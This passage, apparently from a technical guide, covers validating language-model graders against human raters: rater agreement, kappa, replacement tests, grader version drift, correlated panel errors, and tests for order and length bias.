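A team that gives its raters a model's help should therefore keep an unassisted group for comparison and separately check the items the model gets wrong. In these experiments, the overall average alone would have made showing raters the model's reasoning and verdict look slightly helpful. Every kind of help also made raters slower, so the team should not expect to save time.

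### Raters who quietly use a model

Raters may also use a language model on their own initiative. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had run crowd studies with written answers, 44 had noticed answers that appeared to come from a language model. Of those 44, 31 had taken precautions such as warning workers or disabling copy and paste. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using language models for open-ended questions.

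These figures are for written answers, and the rate for ratings could be quite different. Choosing a score takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so raters have less to gain from using a chatbot, at least on easy items. But chatbot use is harder to detect in a score, which has no writing style. In the survey, the two most common clues were writing style and suspiciously fast completion.

Raters' undisclosed use of chatbots is worrying because a chatbot usually gives a verdict together with reasons, and that combination misled raters in the fact-checking experiment. It can also make a model grader look better than it is. Suppose raters working alone agree with the grader 75% of the time, but 30% of ratings come from a chatbot that agrees with it 95% of the time. Measured agreement rises to 81%, although the grader still agrees with human judgment only 75% of the time.

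To check whether raters are using chatbots, teams can include items that popular chatbots are known to get wrong, or have a few people rate a sample under supervision and compare the results. They can also ask raters directly, without threatening their pay. Nine of the 44 researchers knew about model use because workers had told them without being asked.

### How many people should rate each item

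If a team only wants a system's average score, it should usually spend its budget on more items before it pays for more raters per item. With *N* judgments in total and *k* different raters for each item, the variance of the average is:

variance = (*k* × variance between items + variance between ratings of the same item) / *N*

This is smallest when *k* is 1, if new items are cheap and each rater's errors are independent. The team still needs several ratings on some items, because it can't measure agreement from one rating per item.

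Several ratings also allow a majority vote, which improves accuracy most when raters make different mistakes. If every Prolific rater had a 75.1% chance of being right on every sentence, independently of the others, a majority of five would be right about 90% of the time. Jain and colleagues had an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence in that round, but both of their figures for majority-vote accuracy were well below 90%. This suggests that raters tended to make mistakes on the same sentences.

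### Error, ambiguity and values

A majority vote assumes that an item has a right answer and that raters find it more often than not. These assumptions are reasonable when people disagree because some misread the item or missed evidence, but not when the instructions are ambiguous or the raters want different things.

The Thai bar-exam study that Nagl reviews is a clear case of ambiguity. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners graded the same 15 answers using the same official rules and model solutions. Their agreement was 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Excluding three of the answers raised it to 0.73.

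Those three answers reached the correct conclusion but did not cite the section of the law that decided the case. The rules allow at most 1 point for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning, but they don't cover a missing citation. One examiner gave the answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. Fifteen answers are too few to estimate alpha precisely (the 95% interval around 0.36 runs from −0.09 to 0.71), but it is clear enough that the disagreement came from this gap in the rules.

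One of these answers received 1, 7 and 8. The average is 5.3, which fits neither reading of the rules. A majority vote would favour the lenient reading, but only because two of these three examiners happened to hold it. The exam board would do better to decide how many marks to deduct for a missing citation.

Clearer rules might not make the psychiatrists agree. In interviews with Jafari and colleagues, the psychiatrists described different approaches to care, which the researchers call safety-first, engagement-centred and culturally informed. The psychiatrists' ratings also differed in consistent directions, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Averaging the ratings produces a compromise between these approaches that perhaps none of the psychiatrists would endorse.

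There is some evidence that values caused the disagreement, but it is not conclusive. There were only three psychiatrists, and a consistent gap could also appear if one rater scored more harshly. Part of the dispute may also be factual, since whether a very directive reply helps someone in crisis is an empirical question that nobody can answer just by reading the reply.

When raters disagree, a team can investigate the cause by returning the disputed items to them. If extra time or evidence resolves the disagreement, a rater probably made an error. If rewording the instructions resolves it, the instructions were probably ambiguous. Disagreement that remains after both steps is more likely to reflect different values, especially if the same raters take the same sides on item after item. The team then has to decide whose values the score should represent, or report each group's ratings separately.

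### Recording disagreement

A team that stores only the majority label can't later tell a 2–1 split from a unanimous vote. It takes almost no extra work to keep every rating, as the DICES dataset does, and to record how long each one took.

Even a single person's rating can hide uncertainty, because that person may think several answers are reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* calls this rating indeterminacy. Suppose 20% of raters think a comment is clearly toxic, 50% think it is clearly not toxic, and 30% think either label is reasonable. If everyone has to choose one label and the last group splits evenly, 35% will answer "toxic", even though 50% consider that label reasonable. A moderator who wants to remove every comment that at least half of raters consider reasonable to label toxic would wrongly keep this one if they relied on the forced choices.

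The team cannot recover the 50% from the forced choices. The same 35% would appear if 35% of raters were sure the comment was toxic and the other 65% were sure it was not.

Forced-choice ratings can lead a team to choose the wrong grader. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight graders and Mistral Small seventh when judged against forced choices. When the researchers allowed for several reasonable labels, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. The comparison rests partly on simulation, because the existing human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often raters had found both labels reasonable.

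The simplest remedy is to give raters a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option. Otherwise, raters can tick every label they consider reasonable, though this may take them more effort. If a team already has forced-choice data, it can collect both kinds of rating on a small sample. In the experiments, 100 such pairs recovered most of the benefit.

### Agreement as a limit

Agreement between raters limits how closely any model grader can be shown to match them. In the chatbot comparisons that Zheng and colleagues collected, two people preferred the same answer about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Suppose that each comparison has a right answer and that every rater finds it with probability *a*, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

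agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

For agreement of 80%, *a* is about 89%, so a flawless grader would match a single rater only 89% of the time. A grader that matched more often would have to share some of the rater's mistakes. The flawless grader's match rate would rise to 96% against a majority vote of three such raters, so extra ratings are worth buying for the items used to test a grader.

The limit on agreement can be much lower for expert tasks. In trials cited by Jafari and colleagues, clinicians diagnosed the same psychiatric patients, and their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. Jafari and colleagues also cite a review that found most major papers on training models from human feedback report no agreement figures, so readers cannot tell how closely any grader could have matched the human ratings.

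When experts disagree about values or the meaning of a rule, no grader can match them all, and a grader that is close to their average may match none of them. The three main model graders in the Thai study agreed with one another (alpha 0.77) much more than the examiners did. For the answer that the examiners had scored 1, 7 and 8, the model graders gave 5.5, 6 and 5.5. Such a grader would look accurate if compared only with the experts' average, but comparing it with each expert separately would reveal the mismatch.

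## Setting up a model grader and checking it against people

Once a team has careful human ratings, it can test whether a language model could produce the rest. The test covers the whole set-up: the model version, its instructions, any reference answer it is given, and the code that turns its replies into scores. Changing any of these can change the verdicts, so the team should settle on one set-up before checking it against human ratings.

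### Instructions and reference answers

The instructions tell the grader what to reward and how to handle awkward cases. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for German law, gives its grader an exam case, a reference solution and the answer to be marked. The prompt divides 100 points among ten qualities and describes what earns high, middling and low marks on each. It also tells the grader to accept defensible alternatives to the reference solution and not to penalise a mistake again when it affects later steps.

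Instructions also have to suit the place where people will use the answers. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) compared a Japanese machine translation of 79 HealthBench conversations with a version that physicians adapted to Japan, for example by replacing a foreign ambulance number with 119. Among the criteria whose wording differed, 17.7% of verdicts on the same answers changed, compared with 7.3% when the grader graded again. The ranking of 18 models stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.817), so a team that looked only at the ranking would have missed most of these errors.

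A reference answer helps when the grader may not know the answer, but references are often incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), graders that compared 624 answers with references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the reference left out a correct alternative. For 26 correct answers missing from the references, graders with only the references gave average scores of about 0.3 out of 1, while graders that also saw retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch needs a further check.

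Graders may also ignore the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and found that graders often relied on what they had learned in training instead. This is a problem when the reference is right and the grader is wrong, for instance about something that changed after its training. Having the grader write its own reference doesn't solve this. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that doing so improved the grader's verdicts on questions it could answer but worsened them on questions it got wrong.

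### Reasoning before the verdict

A grader can give a verdict immediately or reason through the answer first. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that models with reasoning switched on were more accurate and less easily biased than the same kind of model without it. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared the two modes in Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and found less room for improvement in the larger ones, which were already better graders. These models are all small, so the results don't show how much the strongest graders gain. Reasoning also takes more compute, because the grader writes more text.

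Asking a model to explain itself is less reliable than using a model trained to reason. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) tried step-by-step prompts on four models from 2024, and performance fell in 45% of cases. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), removing the explanation generally made verdicts less consistent on easier items. On harder items, weaker models often got much worse without it, but a few of the strongest stayed about the same or improved slightly. A team with trusted labels can run its grader with and without explanations to see whether paying for them improves the verdicts.

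### What happens when the grader changes

Replacing the grader can change the scores of unchanged answers. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, studied upgrades to larger Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and to later releases of MiniMax M2. They ran 18 tests of single upgrade steps on three sets of pairwise comparisons. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gave a statistically clear gain, and only on two of the sets. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, it raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. On PandaLM, which covers a broader range of requests, the largest Qwen3 model was no better than the smallest (76.9% against 77.9%). No MiniMax release differed from the one before by more than 2.2 percentage points.

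The best grader also varied with the task. GLM-5.1 came first on LLMBar with 90.0%, MiniMax-M2.7 on PandaLM with 85.7%, and mimo-v2-pro on a sample of user votes from Chatbot Arena with 74.2%. A team that picks its grader from one public ranking could easily pick the wrong one for its own task.

Two graders with similar accuracy can still select different outputs. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), researchers switched the grader in a proposal-scoring system from Mistral Small 3.1 to version 3.2 and left the rest of the system alone. The switch replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, and the new grader gave 93% of all proposals the same score, which left little basis for ranking them. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, all five version changes altered how severely the grader marked. Agreement with human markers rose after two changes, fell after two,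 and showed no clear change after the fifth.

Teams should record the exact version of the grader model and keep it fixed for as long as they want to compare scores. A fixed version can still give different verdicts on repeat runs. When *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 for this, one changed its verdict on 5.2% of items and the other on 14.7%. If a provider withdraws the old version, the team can regrade its earlier outputs with the new one, so that a change of grader isn't mistaken for progress.

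Some hosted models change without notice. To detect this, *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes mixing a fixed set of human-labelled items into the grader's work. The items and labels stay the same, so a lasting shift in their scores suggests that the grader has changed. An unchanged grader can also come to agree less with people when users start asking different things, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls judge drift. The fixed set won't detect this, so people have to label some recent outputs too.

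### Why a panel adds less than it seems to

If verdicts depend so much on the grader, it is natural to use several and take a majority vote. As with human raters, this helps most when they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither, and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. The value of the panel depends on *r*, the average correlation between two graders' errors:

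effective number of votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Nine graders (*k* = 9) are worth nine independent votes if they are uncorrelated and one if they are perfectly correlated. Kohli measured *r* = 0.391, which gives 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more graders with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine graders was right on 72.0% of the pairs, while Kohli's simulation of independent graders predicted about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The best single grader scored 71.8%, and on a second dataset it beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%. A panel can still help a team that doesn't know which grader is best, since Kohli's error rates imply that the average member scored only 67.5% on the first dataset. But a team with trusted labels can use them to find a good grader and may not need a panel.

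Using graders from different developers doesn't make their errors independent. Kohli's nine graders came from seven developers, but their errors were still correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten graders were worth 3.5 independent votes, and they shared errors across model families, prompt styles and training seeds.

Asking one model repeatedly is usually worse. Yang, Hou and Yang found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes from the same Qwen3 model on LLMBar. The smallest model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, but it started below 50%, so independent votes would not have helped it either. Their predictions for all the single-model panels are better evidence. On LLMBar, the median prediction error was 7.8 percentage points when they assumed independent votes and 0.8 when they allowed for the correlation.

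They also had pairs of graders debate. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 together reached 89.7%, much better than Qwen3-4B alone but slightly below the 90.0% that GLM-5.1 scored alone. The debate figures are hard to interpret because the software recorded any first-round reply it couldn't read as a vote for answer A, and nobody kept the raw replies. Yang, Hou and Yang recommend reporting how many replies the software could read, what it did with the others, and how strongly the graders' errors correlated.

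### Agreement beyond chance

A team can find some faults in a model grader before it pays for any expert time, though checking the grader's accuracy takes human labels. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) screened five graders for a dental hygiene coach by looking for missing scores, out-of-range scores and scores that never varied. They also compared the graders with one another, but stress that graders can agree because they share a bias.

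The simplest check is the share of items on which the grader and a person give the same verdict. This can flatter a lenient grader when most answers are good, as Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports from Google's guidance on auditing graders. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

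Chance agreement is the sum, over all labels, of the share of items one judge gives that label times the share the other judge gives it. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose people label 95% of answers safe, and a grader labels every answer safe. The grader agrees with people 95% of the time, but chance agreement is also 95% (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0), so kappa is 0. Now suppose another grader catches four of the five unsafe answers in every hundred and wrongly flags four safe ones. It also agrees with people 95% of the time, but its kappa is about 0.59.

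If two judges choose between two options and each picks each option half the time, they would agree 50% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 85% of the time, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.70.

Kappa doesn't show which kinds of mistakes the grader makes. A grader that misses dangerous answers can have the same kappa as one that rejects harmless answers, so the team should also report how often the grader is right on good answers and on bad ones. The team will need both rates if it wants to correct the grader's scores.

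### Twenty-one graders on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues used kappa to compare 21 graders from nine providers in March and April 2026. They collected about 541,000 judgments in 118 runs on three benchmarks, which use different kinds of label:

| Benchmark | What the label records | Comparisons | Lowest kappa | Highest kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Which answer people preferred, or a tie | 2,391 | 0.376 | 0.511 |
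| JudgeBench | Which answer is correct | 350 | 0.271 | 0.875 |
| RewardBench | Which answer was chosen over the other | 2,981 | 0.616 | 0.898 |

The graders agreed with preference labels to a similar degree, but their agreement with correctness labels varied widely. For example, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 had kappas of 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench's preference labels, but 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench's correctness labels. A team that validated its grader only on preferences would have seen almost no improvement over two model generations.

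The graders' rankings changed a lot between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Eleven of the 21 graders moved by at least four places across the three benchmarks, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top four. Some of these changes mean little, because neighbouring graders on MT-Bench were typically less than 0.01 apart. Llama's drop was more serious, because its kappa fell from 0.465 to 0.283.

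Raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every grader. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance. They put chance agreement near one third, because there are three possible verdicts, and equate raw agreement of 80% to 85% with a kappa near 0.48. But the formula gives a different result:

(0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.78

A kappa of 0.48 would require raw agreement of only about 65%. The reported raw agreement is 20 points higher, probably because it leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If a quarter of the comparisons were ties and the grader almost never matched them, 85% agreement on the rest would be about 65% overall. RewardBench has no ties, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 95.6% there should give a kappa of about 0.91, close to the reported 0.898. The low MT-Bench kappas therefore probably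 reflect the grader's trouble with ties as well as the correction for chance agreement.

This doesn't undermine the advice to report kappa, which is the first step in the validation protocol that Norman and colleagues propose:

1. Report kappa or a similar measure alongside raw agreement, and treat it as the main result.
2. Show each pair in both orders and measure how often the grader favours one position.
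3. Repeat the grading at least three times, with randomness turned down and stored replies switched off.
4. Test the grader on at least two benchmarks, one with preference labels and one with correctness labels.
5. If repeat reliability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the grader reliable.

The protocol takes little work because it can run entirely on public benchmarks, but those benchmarks can't establish that a grader works on the team's own task. The study covers only English text and one grading prompt. Several models also ran with their reasoning switched off or restricted, and they might have graded better with full reasoning.

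### Could the grader replace one human rater?

Kappa does not establish how much agreement is enough when experts disagree with each other. Calderon and colleagues propose a test of whether the grader does about as well as one more human rater would. It needs at least three raters and, for most tasks, 50 to 100 items.

Suppose that raters A, B and C have labelled the same items. The team sets A's ratings aside and checks, item by item, whether the grader or A comes closer to the ratings from B and C. It then calculates two shares: how often the grader does at least as well as A, and how often A does at least as well as the grader. Ties count towards both. The grader beats A if, by a statistically clear margin,

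grader's share > A's share − *ε*

The allowance *ε* reflects the cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues use 0.10 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.20 for experts. If A's share is 78% and *ε* is 0.15, the grader needs a share above 63%, so it can win even if it does somewhat worse than A. The team repeats the comparison for B and C, adjusts for multiple tests, and passes the grader if it beats at least half of the raters.

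The allowance is largest for experts because their time costs the most. But mistakes on expert tasks may also do the most harm, so a team grading medical advice might reasonably choose a smaller allowance. The test also uses the other raters' judgments as the standard, so a grader that shares their mistakes scores better for it.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. None passed on MT-Bench, even though GPT-4 had matched people's preferences about 80% of the time in the original study. On images of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with shape, so testing each criterion separately is worthwhile. The test can also compare prompts. On a set of rated summaries, adding four labelled examples to the prompt helped all four models tried, but on each of the other four datasets GPT-4o did worse with the examples.

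The German legal study shows why the choice of outputs in the test matters as much as the choice of raters. Nagl and colleagues had five reviewers grade 45 exam solutions without knowing their source, and three reviewers graded each solution. People had written 15 of the solutions unaided and 15 with AI help, and models had written the other 15. GPT-5.4-mini beat three of the five reviewers on the 30 solutions by people, a winning rate of 0.60, which is a pass, but it beat none of them on the model-written solutions.

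The average scores did not show this. GPT-5.4-mini's average was within half a point (out of 100) of the reviewers' average for both groups. But its scores for individual model-written solutions had larger errors, and their correlation with the reviewers' scores fell from 0.76 to 0.64. The other five graders in the study also did worse on model-written solutions.

Each reviewer had graded only 7 to 21 solutions, and the 95% interval around the passing score of 0.60 runs from 0.15 to 0.95. With just 15 model-written solutions, even a good grader could fail for lack of data. Still, the grader did at least as well as the reviewer it was replacing on 62% of the solutions by people and 41% of those by models, and that difference doesn't depend on statistical significance. Most teams want to grade model outputs, so they should test their grader on recent outputs from the models they are developing.

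### HealthBench's grader and its physicians

HealthBench's designers compared GPT-4.1's grading with that of physicians. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), the comparison used 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether answers met particular criteria, usually with two physicians per case. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians 55% to 75% of the time, the same range as agreement between physicians.

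The model grader's macro F1 score was 0.709. F1 accounts for both wrongly applying a label and wrongly withholding it. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer label counts equally. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that marked everything as met would agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

The physicians split on 22.5% of cases, but only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts came from some physicians being stricter than others. The psychiatrists in the earlier study, by contrast, differed in consistent directions. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Writing fuller, clearer test cases might raise agreement a little, though these problems explained only about 3% of the variation.

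*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) later set a formal pass mark for graders. A grader passes if its macro F1 is at least the lower quartile of three physicians' scores, or if its 95% interval includes their average. The second condition gets easier to meet with less data, because a smaller sample gives a wider interval. The replacement test is safer because it gets harder to pass with less data, so a team can't pass a doubtful grader by checking fewer items.

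Matching one physician is also a lower standard than matching a group. Individual mistakes partly cancel out across a group, but a single grader may repeat the same mistake in every conversation where it comes up.

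## Testing for bias towards order, length and formatting

A model grader that agrees with people fairly well may still react to things that should not matter, such as which answer comes first. A team can test for this without human labels by changing one such feature, grading again and counting the verdicts that reverse. Reversals are easy to interpret when only the order changes, because swapping two answers can't change which is better. They are harder to interpret when length or formatting changes, because the rewrite may also change the answer's quality.

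### Showing every pair both ways round

Suppose two versions of an assistant are equally good, but the grader decides 20% of comparisons by picking whichever answer comes first. If the team always shows the new version first, the new version wins those 20% and half of the rest, or 60% in total. Randomising the order brings this back to 50%, but the verdicts that depend on position are now random. A new version that would win 62.5% of comparisons on quality alone would win only 60%.

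The test for order bias has four steps:

1. Grade a few hundred pairs twice, swapping the two answers the second time.
2. Count the pairs on which the winner changes. Their share is the reversal rate.
3. Count how often the grader picks the first position across all the verdicts. Each answer appears once in each position, so an unbiased grader picks the first position 50% of the time. The distance from 50% is the position bias.
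4. Grade the same pairs again without swapping them, to see how many verdicts change anyway.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found that Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 9.3% of its verdicts on everyday requests when they sent the same prompt again. A reversal rate of 10% after swapping the order of the answers would therefore be almost no evidence of order bias, so the researchers subtract the changes that repetition causes and treat only the excess as bias.

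Norman and colleagues measured position bias on MT-Bench for all 21 of their graders, and reversals on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench for 17 of them. Five of the graders illustrate the range:

| Grader | Repeat reliability (MT-Bench) | Position bias (MT-Bench) | Reversals (MT-Bench) | Reversals (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
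| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Qwen 3 8B had both the highest repeat reliability and the highest position bias, which makes it the clearest case of a consistent but biased grader. MiniMax M2.7 reversed its verdicts nearly as often on MT-Bench but had little position bias, so its reversals probably came mostly from noise.

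The exact sizes of these biases are doubtful. Without ties, position bias can be at most half the reversal rate, because a reversal gives the favoured position only one extra win in two gradings. Qwen's 0.192 is about equal to its reversal rate, so the published figures may be double what the definition implies, or ties may have affected them. The ranking of the graders is probably more reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest position bias, 0.002, so a team that tests it and then switches to the cheaper Flash model from the same family may introduce a bias that the test had ruled out.

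The reversal rate also depends on the pairs being compared. The median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, and *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) notes that order bias varies with the gap in quality between the answers. Successive versions of one assistant are often close in quality, so a team should run the test on its own pairs.

Order bias has shrunk in the newest general-purpose models. For the five graders from 2026 that Lukassen and colleagues tested, swapping the options changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than repetition did, compared with 37 and 21 for two graders from 2024. But all eight of the typed decision models they tested, which return a probability for each option without writing any text and cost about a thirty-seventh as much, had a clear order bias. Swapping changed up to 24 more of their verdicts in 100 than repetition did, despite a prompt to ignore the order.

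Grading in both orders and averaging the two probabilities removes the position bias of such a model, but doubles the number of grading calls. For graders that return only a verdict, the usual rule is to keep the verdict if it is the same in both orders and otherwise record a tie. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this rule on five graders. Agreement with people on MT-Bench rose by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points, but accuracy on LLMBar fell by 1.5 to 11.1 points. LLMBar always has a right answer, so every tie counted as a mistake, even though a grader that picks a different answer in each order must have been right once. Counting a tie as half a win avoids this penalty.

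### Correcting a win rate for length

Length became a prominent problem through AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a grader compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared new answers from the baseline, a version of GPT-4, with its standard answers. The new answers won 22.9% of comparisons when the model was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give plenty of detail, so anyone could raise a model's score by changing one instruction.

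Their remedy is a regression that estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long:

log-odds of winning = model's advantage + length effect + request effect

1. For each request, record the grader's preference and the difference in length between the two answers.
2. Divide the difference by its standard deviation and apply the tanh function, which levels off at −1 and 1. Beyond a certain point, extra length then makes hardly any difference.
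3. Fit a logistic regression with a constant for the model's advantage over the baseline, a coefficient for length, and a term for the difficulty of each request. The difficulty values come from the results of many models.
4. Set the length term to zero, predict the probability of winning each comparison, and average the predictions.

A win rate of 60%, for example, corresponds to log-odds of about 0.41. If every comparison had the same log-odds and length contributed 0.30, removing the effect of length would leave 0.11, which corresponds to a length-controlled win rate of about 53%.

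The correction narrowed the gap between the concise and detailed versions of the baseline, which then scored 41.9% and 51.6%. The regression used for the correction can't easily separate a model's advantage from the effect of length when the model's answers are all longer than the baseline's by a similar amount. The length coefficient also includes any real benefit of longer answers.

### Two ways to measure length bias

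Researchers disagree about whether length still matters for current graders. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict on MT-Bench for all 21 graders. They concluded that length bias had become much smaller, but warned that they had used only one grading prompt.

*Auditing the Judge* (Koo, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and Yonsei University, first examined cases where people and model graders disagreed, to find features that might mislead the graders. It then took cases where they agreed, changed one feature of the answers at a time, and counted how often the grader's decision changed. Changing the length of an answer reversed GPT-4o's verdict in 36.6% of cases, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026).

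GPT-4o happens to appear in three studies that tested for length bias in different ways:

| Study | What the researchers measured | Result for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | Correlation between length difference and verdict in existing pairs | 0.003 |
| Soumik | Share choosing a padded answer minus share choosing the original | −0.04 |
| Koo and colleagues, as reported by EconoTimes | Share of verdicts that reversed after a change of length | 36.6% |

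These results could all be correct. A correlation shows whether longer answers won more often in a particular set of pairs, whereas rewriting an answer to change its length shows whether the verdict would change too. If a grader favours longer answers on some questions and shorter ones equally often on others, rewriting will reverse many verdicts but the correlation will be zero. Soumik's measure will also be zero, because it subtracts one kind of preference from the other.

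Differences in quality can also hide or mimic a bias in existing pairs. If the longer answers happen to be slightly worse, a grader's preference for length may cancel out their disadvantage. If they happen to be better, an unbiased grader's judgments will still correlate positively with length.

Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove a related result for panels of graders. In their simplest model, a panel's scores for an answer are

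*x* = *uq* + *vc*

where *q* is quality, *c* is a surface feature, and *u* and *v* are the patterns in which each of them moves the graders' scores. If *q* and *c* vary independently and by the same amount, other choices of *u* and *v* fit the scores equally well, so even unlimited scores can't reveal which pattern is quality. A rewrite that changes *c* by *δ* and leaves *q* alone changes the scores by *vδ* plus noise, which reveals the surface pattern. Recording the length of each answer helps, but only if longer answers aren't also better or worse for reasons that nobody measured.

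The correlations that Norman and colleagues report are also surprisingly small. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of around 0.02, yet every grader's was below 0.011. Chen and colleagues found that surface features such as length and punctuation predicted about two thirds of the human votes on MT-Bench, so graders that usually agree with those votes should show some association with length too. One possible explanation is that the software recorded verdicts by position but did not reverse the length difference when the answers were swapped. The two halves of the data would then cancel out, and every grader would score close to zero. The paper's definition of the measure doesn't rule this out. Soumik had to correct a similar mix-up between position and length, and the correction changed which graders seemed to prefer longer answers.

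Random variation probably explains little of the 36.6% figure, since Lukassen and colleagues found that GPT-4o changed only 1.5% to 4.6% of its verdicts when they repeated a prompt. But rewriting an answer to a new length can easily add or remove something useful, so some reversals may have been right. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, and newer graders can behave differently.

For a research loop, rewriting is the more relevant test, because developers often change the length of an assistant's answers between versions. The test also has to be applied to both the better and the worse answer. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), whose test is widely used, lengthens only the worse answer, so a grader that penalizes padding will keep choosing the better answer and look unbiased. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer as well, all five graders from 2026 changed enough verdicts to count as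 biased. GPT-3.5 Turbo had favored padded answers, while the newer graders penalized them.

A team can run the test as follows:

1. Pad the better answer in some pairs and the worse answer in others, without adding any facts.
2. Shorten answers in the same way, removing repetition but no content.
3. Have people check a sample of the rewrites for changes in meaning.
4. Paraphrase some answers at their original length, to see how many verdicts change after any rewrite at all.
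5. Count reversals towards the longer and the shorter answer separately, and compare them with the reversals after a paraphrase.

The paraphrases are worth including. Lukassen and colleagues tested for prejudice by adding notes to the prompt saying that an assistant was, for example, a refugee. These notes changed some of the typed decision models' verdicts, but no more than a note saying the assistant was a software engineer did.

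Reversals are most common where the grader was initially unsure. In most of the tests on typed decision models, irrelevant changes reversed 30% of the verdicts a model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. A bias that hardly affects comparisons between a strong and a weak assistant could therefore decide a comparison between two similar versions.

### When longer answers are better

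People often want the longer answer because it tells them more, so preferring it isn't necessarily a bias. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) splits a win rate into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. In the paper's experiments, length affected verdicts by changing the information mass.

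The haemophilia example shows the two components. Someone could lengthen answer B by adding specific doses of clotting factor, which would earn 8 more points on the rubric if the doses were correct, or by repeating the advice about fluids, which would earn none. A grader would be right to prefer the version with correct doses.

Soumik tested whether graders can tell these cases apart. In 50 pairs, one answer was a version of the other that had grown to about 2.8 times the length without gaining new facts. In 25 other pairs, one answer was complete and the other stopped after about 40% of the text. All five graders chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. On the padded pairs they differed:

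| Grader | Share choosing the padded answer minus share choosing the original |
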